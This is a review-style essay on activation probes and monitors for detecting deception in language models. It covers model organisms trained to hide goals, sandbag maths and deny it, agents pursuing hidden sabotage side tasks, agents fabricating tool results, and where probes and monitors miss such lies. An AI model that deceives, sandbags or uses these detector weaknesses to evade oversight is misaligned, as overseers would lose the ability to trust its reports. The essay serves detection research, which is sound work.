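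Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations, not those of the Gemini models that wrote the false reports. Their probe therefore can't measure the Gemini models' internal states. GLM may represent that a report conflicts with an earlier error message, and the probe may be detecting this. Such a detector could be useful for models whose activations are not public, but it can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

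Hollinsworth and colleagues read the agent's own activations and got much better results. They trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no", which cancels out some of the effect of the surrounding text. On a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, on the biggest Qwen model, one probe's detection rate for steps taken after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using Kimi K3.

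Some of these probes were more complex than a single direction, but the added complexity made little difference on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where averaging linear probes from several layers gave an AUROC of 0.89 and the more complex probes reached 0.98. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the largest amount the researchers tried.

Hollinsworth and colleagues nevertheless warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. They set each threshold using the same harmless steps they measured performance on, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse. In a second set of environments, with longer episodes, general questions produced too many false positives, so they had to ask whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task", the misbehaviour they had planted.

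<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: S9 (a full-text copy of Goldowsky-Dill et al.) is unused, because the tool's refusal also covered copies found elsewhere and your check is still open. The failures that paper describes are therefore missing; its results come from the official abstract (S8) and the method details from S4. -->

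## One direction or many

A deception probe may work on one test and fail on another for either of two reasons. The model may have no single direction that covers both kinds of deception, or it may have one that the probe missed because a different direction also fit the training examples. Recent studies have found many such failures, but most of the tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

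### What "not linear" can mean

Different kinds of deception might each have a direction of their own. Suppose the purchasing agent can mislead the manager by giving a false price for supplier A or by leaving A out of the report, and suppose that a layer has only two numbers:

| Report | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (−1, 1) | Score along (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
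| False price | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Omission | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a model represents an honest report at (0, 0), a false price at (1, 0) and an omission at (−1, 1). A probe trained on honest reports and false prices would use the difference between them, (1, 0). It would score the omission below the honest report, so its AUROC on omissions would be 0. A probe trained on honest reports and omissions would use (−1, 1) and score the false price below the honest report, so it would fail on false prices in the same way. But the direction (1, 3) scores both kinds of deception above the honest report, so a single direction can detect both even when each probe fails completely on the other's examples. If the omission were at (−1, 0) instead, no direction would work, because the honest report would lie midway between the two deceptive ones.

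The activations might also form a curve. The standard example is the circle of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues described in 2024. A linear probe can still pick out one day on that circle. But if honest replies clustered in the middle and deceptive ones formed a ring around them, no straight line would separate the two. A probe that measured distance from the centre could still tell them apart.

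Finally, deception might be a combination of features, such as a mismatch between what the agent represents about supplier B and what it writes. A weighted sum of the two features can't detect the mismatch, but a probe that multiplies them can.

Broader training data could help a linear probe with the false prices and omissions in the table, but not with a ring or an uncomputed mismatch, which require a more expressive probe.

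### Matching probes to kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined how much a probe depends on the instructions used to create its training examples. They followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which places the same fact after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. Seven were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking, and the other 34 expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

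Across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens, the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. The result for Llama-3.3-70B was almost the same, at 71.0%. These percentages partly reflect how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma experiment covered only three layers. Still, a researcher who tries only one pair of instructions hasn't tested the factor that affected AUROC most.

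Natarajan and colleagues then compared probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original general instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each test, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit because the researchers ran every probe on each test and kept the one that scored best. Someone monitoring a model in use has no labels to help them choose a probe, and may not know what kind of deception to expect. Choosing the best probe after seeing the scores also inflates the gain by chance. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still score about 0.05 above the average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since the probes score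 the same replies and tend to make similar errors.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether luck explained the differences between probes by choosing the best probe on half of each test and scoring it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so the differences are partly real. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception one wants to catch.

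They also created test replies for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so that they knew the kind in advance. The matching probe did better than the general one for 12 kinds and ranked among the top three for eight, where chance would give about three. They take this as a sign that the ceiling is reachable when the kind of deception is known. I think the results need only mean that matching often helps, since at least three other probes did better for the other eight kinds. The test was also fairly close to the training, because the researchers again produced deception by instructing the model to deceive.

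The gains differed greatly between tests. On a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the general probe already scored 0.984, and matching added only 0.001. The largest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they say in neutral conditions. The general probe scored 0.374 on these questions, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Reversing the general probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement came from correcting the probe's direction.

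The 16 probes found fewer than 16 separate directions. They fell into four groups, and the scores from six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a fresh linear probe on part of each test, it scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. So nearly every test had a direction that separated its own honest and deceptive replies, but the general probe lacked one that worked across tests.

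### Counting directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) had models write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two apart. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the probes were close to chance on Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 0.8 to 0.9 accuracy on models with 7 to 14 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work and that of Natarajan and colleagues as evidence that models may represent deception along many directions.

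Boxo and colleagues used a procedure that trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations and trains another probe on what is left. If later probes still succeed, the information wasn't confined to the first direction, but this doesn't mean that a detector needs every direction the procedure finds. In the worked example with three numbers, the average deceptive reply differed from the average honest one by (2, 1, 0). If the first probe relied only on the first number, removing that number would leave the difference in the second, which a new probe could use. The procedure would then count two directions, although the single direction (2, 1, 0) joins the two averages.

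*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* claims to have "decisively" rejected the single-direction hypothesis. It trained probes on the first k *principal components* of the activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Across four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.61–0.80 with one component, 0.91–0.99 with five and at least 0.994 with fifty.

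This experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because a linear probe on fifty components still reads a single direction. If the columns of a matrix V are the components, the probe first computes Vᵀx and then applies its weights w:

$$w\cdot(V^{\top}x) = (Vw)\cdot x.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary score along the direction Vw. The experiment shows that activations don't vary most along this direction, and there was little reason to expect that they would. Ordinary linear probes in the same paper scored at least 0.998 on the same data. A small neural network scored about the same, so there was hardly any curved structure left to find.

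### Why probes fail to transfer

The paper's transfer tests are more serious evidence against a shared direction. They cover false answers given on instruction, deception in roleplay, and contradictions of belief from MASK. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on roleplay | Tested on MASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed falsehoods | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
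| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was perfect on its own kind of deception and mostly useless or worse on the others. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target kind of deception didn't help. The paper concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow.

However, a score of 0.15 is much further from guessing than 0.46 is. The probe was detecting something closely related to the labels, but with the sign reversed. The same happened with the probes for false prices and omissions, and they had a common direction. Marks and Tegmark found a real example of opposite truth directions, for statements and their negations, and training on both together helped. We can't tell from the transfer scores whether that would work here.

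A further experiment in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* shows how much the training data can matter. It had the models reply in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. Probes trained only on plain replies did worse on larger models and fell to chance on the largest. The researcher then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the one with 27 billion. These probes were still linear, so a direction that worked across the styles existed even though the earlier probes had missed it. However, the models were always instructed to deceive, and a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

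Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a direction shared by different kinds of deception. They trained probes on roleplaying scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on replies about insider trading and on sandbagging. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading, 0.874 on another insider-trading test, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

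They then searched the first 100 principal components of the roleplaying data for a small set that would transfer. At each step they added the component that most improved the score on the target, but they fitted the probe's weights only to the roleplaying examples. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to one trained on the target itself, reaching about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The roleplaying data could therefore have produced a direction that worked, but the ordinary probe relied on other components, which separated the training examples well and didn't transfer.

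The search used labels from the target, so these scores are also ceilings. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the replies that scored highest and lowest on each component and rate how widely the contrast between them would apply. A probe built from the 19 components with the best ratings scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. That closed 78% of the gap to the ceiling for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. So one direction improved detection in both settings, but it was still poor at detecting sandbagging.

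Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether more complex probes would transfer better. They trained seven kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lie. One kind was a quadratic probe, which can multiply features together and so could in principle detect a mismatch. Two-thirds of the way through the model, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Linear | Quadratic | Trained on the test's own data |
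| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing someone of a falsehood about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The extra flexibility did not generally improve performance. The probes in the last column are also linear, and they did far better because they were trained on examples of the relevant kind of lie. The comparison isn't exact, since those probes used activations from after a follow-up question and the others used activations from the original reply. No single depth was best either. For wrong answers in a harmful context, the linear probe scored 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 at the deeper layer.

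Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from a collection of about 65,000 examples. They expected fabrications to be the easiest to detect, because a fabrication directly contradicts the truth while an omission may contain no false statement. They report that the type of lie in the training data substantially changes what a probe can detect, which suggests that using more varied examples helps more than using a bigger probe.

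### Broader data and more expressive probes

Earlier probes were often trained on very little data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight of them and notes that they differ mainly in their training data. In response, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a much larger training set called FIBS. It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, including deception games, replies written under pressure to lie, and agents that misreport what their tools returned.

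About three-quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The reply can be "Yes" or "No", and either can be a lie:

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

This is the mismatch problem again. If a linear probe classifies all four cases correctly, the model must already have combined the earlier answer with the reply and made the result readable along a direction.

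Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on this data. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes at several layers, and the second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The third combines several layers and measures how features vary together across tokens. The most complex is a small transformer that can relate any layer and token to any other.

On the sabotage tests in SHADE-Arena, all four types did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models, except Kimi K3, their AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. On a second set of agent tasks, BashArena, the best probe scored 0.980 and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.976.

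FIBS is broad, but most of its situations are artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text that each model reads. FAR.AI's follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), introduces a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios in several domains. It uses the dataset to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models grow. Such scenarios can widen the range of simulated deception, but they can't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm on real work.

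### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

In nearly all of FIBS, the transcript contains the evidence that a statement is false. A probe might learn to detect these contradictions without learning anything about the model's beliefs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text alone.

One test used exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The model then received a hint, an answer key that pointed to a different answer. When it followed the hint, it was asked whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" were compared. The two more complex types of probe consistently beat the simpler ones. Another test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often make false statements. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least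 0.98 on this test, except on the smallest model. The test included only answers that a judging model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

The hidden-goal test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a secret aim and deny having it. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney and colleagues found that when a prompt told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. They concluded that existing detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes.

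Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The model denied having any of them, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones without the written reasoning. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On two models trained to conceal the user's gender, it was 0.81 and 0.83.

The probe scored only 0.63 on the last model, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The score rose to 0.93 after the researchers added an example of the bad behaviour to the conversation. They argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. They support this with a separate tool for interpreting activations. The explanation is plausible, but if it can be used for every lie the probe misses, it becomes hard to show that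 the probe has failed.

These results are much better than the earlier ones. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, so the test gives little evidence about lies that leave no trace there. The probes also did no better than a simple baseline that compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and to a denial. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the most complex probe.

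The remaining model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same false positive rate, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing. Training had kept the model's behaviour with free users close to the original, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to them.

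### Whether the direction survives

The FIBS results support a modest version of the assumption that deception appears as a linear direction. On most of the larger models, averaged linear probes detected sabotage almost as well as a transformer, which they could do only if the models had computed something like "this answer is false" and made it linearly readable. Where more complex probes did better, as on Kimi K3 and in the test with hints, the linear probes missed some useful information.

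The follow-up question also changes what the probe has to detect. An agent may have forged a file, left out a price or worked on a secret task, but when asked about it directly, it falsely answers "No" in each case. These false denials could share a direction even if forgery and omission look different while the agent is committing them. Moustafa and colleagues tested a follow-up probe whose average AUROC was only 0.41, so the question isn't enough by itself. Broad training data also seems to be needed.

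Whether the final score comes from one direction or from a transformer that combines hundreds matters little for monitoring, but it matters a great deal for the claim that deceiving has its own linear variable. The transformer can compute the mismatch itself from the monitored model's stored belief and written answer, so its success is not evidence that the monitored model represents the lie.

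## What a deception probe responds to

Suppose a probe gives a high score whenever the purchasing agent writes "B is the cheapest". The score might depend on whether B is the cheapest, or on whether the agent believes it is. It might also depend on whether someone told the agent to lie, on the character the agent is playing, or on which answer it is about to give. In ordinary honest conversations, most of these factors are correlated, so a probe can do well on them whichever factor it measures.

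### The truth and the next answer

A probe might be meant to detect whether B is the cheapest, so that an auditor can compare its reading with the agent's report, as Burns and colleagues planned.

| Report | B is the cheapest | The agent says B is the cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 1 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | 1 |

If the training data contains only honest reports, the agent's answer always matches the truth. A probe that learned to track the answer instead of the truth would fit this data perfectly, but it would give the reverse of the truth whenever the agent lied. Its readings would always match what the agent wrote, so an auditor looking for a mismatch would never find a lie.

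*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) produced this confusion in a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite value to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the prompt changes which letter stands for which value each time, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising one letter.

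Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to every rival in the evaluation. A last-layer truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But with allies, the true value and the answer that the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained to read one is also a probe trained to read the other. With rivals they are opposites, and reversing every label turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. For this probe, therefore,

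$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

The probe that scored 0.006 as a truth detector scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

Honest training data doesn't always produce this reversal. In several of the models that showed it, the same kind of probe recovered the truth perfectly at earlier layers, and the reversal appeared only at later ones, perhaps as the model prepared its answer. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

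Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about rivals. Probes trained afresh for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained on a separate reference wording and then left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals instead. More testing on honest conversations wouldn't have revealed this difference. A researcher who retrains the probe for every condition can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model, such as a reversal of its representation of truth.

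The obvious remedy, training on lies as well as honest answers, requires labelled lies, which nobody has for a model they haven't yet caught lying. In the comparison, the mixed probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt.

Jayabahu tested that last possibility with a version in which the model has to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe performed no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. It could detect a stated value by layer 4, so the delay suggests that it was detecting something the model had computed. However, no model lied reliably in this version. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to inferred ones, the AUROC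 for one model fell to 0.282. Training on both allies and rivals had separated truth from the answer in one task, but it had not produced a truth detector that worked in the next.

### Being told to lie

In the training pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the label records what the instruction asked for, which may not be what the model would do. Jayabahu works out how often the two match. If the model lies at a rate d₀ when told to be honest and d₁ when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, the share of cases in which "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" is

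$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_0)+d_1\big].$$

A model that never lies when told to be honest, and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, gives 80% agreement.

In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't state any value, so none was more of a lie than another. Probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. A high AUROC on instructed pairs may therefore show only that the activations record the instruction. Such probes have also detected concealed insider trading, which suggests that they can learn something more general, but that test raises the separate question of what the model thinks it is doing.

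### The labelling problem

To find out whether a probe detects deception or something that usually accompanies it, researchers need replies they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them. A transcript may be consistent with several claims about the model's beliefs and aims.

If the purchasing agent names the wrong supplier because it misread a quote, a probe that tracks the agent's belief should treat the report like a true one. But if every false statement in the training data is labeled deceptive, the probe can learn to flag mistakes too. Researchers commonly keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes honest mistakes from the test, so the results can't show how often the probe would flag them.

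*Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about language models whose answers disagree with truth probes, considers whether deceit explains the disagreements. If it did, we would expect a distinct group of questions on which the probe strongly indicated one answer and the model confidently gave the other, but no such group appeared. Probes and answers were more like two imperfect ways of making the same prediction. Each was better on some questions, and combining them could improve accuracy. Often the probes did better only because their confidence was more appropriate on questions where the model was unsure. Such a disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a lie unless the model was probably confident of the truth.

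Role-play makes labelling harder. Chat models usually play a helpful and honest assistant, so researchers often use fictional scenarios to get examples of deception. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to make someone believe something false or is just writing a deceptive character's lines. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes. Someone comparing the model's answers with and without the prompt would see a contradiction and call one answer a lie, although the model may have been honest both times.

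Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems and think that none is sufficient alone. Researchers can label knowing falsehoods without establishing why the model said them, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, but they still need to know what the model believes. They can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, an approach Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. If they use model organisms, they still have to determine belief and motive, as with any other model. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on more strategic ones, but researchers need confirmed examples of strategic lies to check this.

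### What the model organisms believed

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the creators had checked only the behaviour. The creators of one group of sandbagging models wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

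In another case, researchers trained a model to follow an encoded instruction and then deny doing so, and Anthropic used this set-up in its tests of lie detectors. Such a model might know that it is following a hidden instruction. Or it might have learned which outputs go with which inputs, and separately learned to answer "no" when asked about it. In that case the "no" might not be a lie, and a lie detector that doesn't respond to it could be working correctly.

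Many of the organisms are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-no questions about its goals and training, four of its answers were false confessions, such as agreeing that it had a hidden objective. They asked the same questions of a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how models are rewarded. It answered that it had a hidden objective, that it did not have a secret objective, and then that it had a secret objective to take over the world. Answers this inconsistent make it hard to treat any particular denial as a lie.

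The labels used to test a probe can also be wrong. One Anthropic test used multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered incorrectly when the prompt suggested the user would misuse the answer. Cooney and colleagues found those labels mostly sound, though 15 questions may have been ambiguous. But for Llama's answers in a similar dataset, their automated checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of the labels on supposedly honest answers, so even a perfect detector would score poorly against them.

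Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own, using seven hidden behaviours and two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. (The 14th combination didn't lie consistently enough.) Some of the models believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English or make up citations about AI safety. To train each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected replies written under that prompt, had another model make small corrections, and trained the original model on the corrected replies without the prompt.

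They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The training examples had included written reasoning, so the model might have been imitating it without holding the belief. To check, they tested whether the belief also affected new tasks. For example, they asked the gender models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models assumed the trained gender in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. An earlier male version by other researchers did so in 49%, and an earlier female version assumed that the user was male in 23%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Even a model that fully held the belief might not reach 100%, because some of the tasks can be done without using it.

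### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first was a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The second, which they call *Did-You-Lie*, reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied. Unlike most earlier probes used with such questions, it is trained on conversations that include the question. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-no questions after its statement and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation except the system prompt, including the model's written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied.

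The test of prompted lies used general-knowledge questions, with 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. It covered 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging because it goes against the worry that lies become harder to detect as models improve. But the trend covers only prompted lies, and nobody had told the models to keep their reasoning from revealing that they were lying.

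The results on the trained organisms were much worse. Balanced accuracy below averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrasting-instructions probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
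| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The contrasting-instructions probe still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary chat, and an auditor who had no labelled lies from the model under investigation would have had to do much the same.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model keep the gender secret, the contrasting-instructions probe scored only 0.5, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the special training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its failure on the trained one probably came from the training. The training may have changed how the model represents its own dishonesty, or the model may no longer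 treat its denial as a lie. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

GPT-5.5 Pro, used as a judge, did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors the judge over the probes, because the judge could read the written reasoning and the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning this way, the judge scored 0.53 on prompted lies, barely better than guessing.

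Some version of this bias seems unavoidable. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a method that reveals the belief. Such a method is already a kind of lie detector, so they can only test on lies that are detectable in some way. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* makes a similar criticism of prompting, since every answer depends on the context and no prompt can avoid that. The most worrying lies may be those that leave no evidence in any setting, and researchers can't add those to a test set with a confirmed label.

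Cooney and colleagues also found a probable error in the best-known result about deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a threshold based on the average score of each harmless reply, but their released code appears to use the scores of individual tokens instead. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive roleplaying replies caught at a 1% false positive rate from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, but it means that a monitor using this threshold would miss about a quarter of the deceptive replies, even on this fairly easy test.

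### Characters and long conversations

If a prompt can change what a model believes, it should also change the readings of a probe that tracks belief. A model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the Sun orbits the Earth when playing Aristotle. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used linear truth probes to study whether such roleplay changes only the model's output or also what it represents as true.

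A character's opinions often match the truth, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a probe tracks. According to the accompanying post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, the main comparison was between claims that people in the character's time believed and claims on the same topics that they rejected. All the claims are false by today's standards, so a probe that tracks present-day truth should score both groups low, while a probe that tracks what the character would say should score the first group higher.

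Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the character. The truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true". An auditor comparing the readings with the answers would have found little contradiction, although the models have access to the modern view.

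This result is reasonable for a harmless history lesson, where a model playing Aristotle shouldn't set off an alarm. But a model could also deceive someone while playing a character. If the purchasing agent adopted the persona of a salesman who sincerely admires supplier B, the truth probe might track the salesman's beliefs, and the false report would look honest.

A conversation can change a probe's readings even if no one assigns the model a character. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The reversal was generally consistent across many layers. It affected information relevant to the conversation, while general facts mostly kept their original readings.

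An auditor who tested a probe late in a long negotiation by asking about capital cities could miss that pattern, because the probe would still work on those questions even though its readings for the suppliers' prices had reversed. The labelling problem also applies here, since a reversed reading could mean that the model's beliefs have changed, that it is playing along, or that it has reorganised the information for some other purpose.

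### Information that can be read but isn't used

As Lee and colleagues pointed out, a model may not use the information that a probe reads. Suppose one layer of the purchasing agent stores the result of comparing the quotes as two numbers, (1, 1) when B is the cheapest and (0, 0) when it isn't, but the agent uses only the second number to write its report. A probe on the first number would be perfectly accurate, but changing that number would have no effect on the report. If only the second number were changed, the report would change and the probe wouldn't detect it.

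Ghosh tested for this by removing the truth directions from the activations while the models played the scholar. If the character had changed the answers by changing what the models represented as true along those directions, the removal should have undone most of the effect, but it reduced the effect by only 0–13%. Ghosh also tried a probe located where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Most of the effect must have come about in some other way. That could still involve truth, because the model might store the same information in directions that the probe didn't find. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect across the four model families and less certain about the mechanism.

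Jayabahu found something similar by steering. In the Gemma model that lied to every rival, adding the direction that perfectly predicted the secret value made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, steering with this direction moved the share of truthful answers on one set of trials between 37% and 52%. Steering with the ally-trained direction, which predicted the truth much less accurately, moved it between 16% and 93%. This makes sense if the ally-trained direction mostly tracks the model's answer. However, steering gave every trial the same push, so it may just have made the model favour one answer regardless of the truth.

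In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B agents tasks that they couldn't complete properly because a tool was broken or a file was missing. An agent could admit this or fabricate a result. For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed which it would do and used activations only from earlier steps.

The detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894, or 0.904 without the last seven of those earlier steps. At the start of a run, its AUROC averaged 0.512, close to guessing, and it rose to 0.800 after ten steps.

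These results show that something in the activations predicts deceptive behaviour well in advance, but it need not be a plan to deceive. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool or searches carelessly might be more likely to fabricate a result later, without having decided to. A monitor that read the same steps as text might also detect these patterns. Li and colleagues labelled the runs by what the agents did, and they caution that their signals aren't direct evidence of intent. Their detector combines activations from every layer and uses a trained network to measure whether they look more like those from honest or deceptive runs, so it isn't a single direction.

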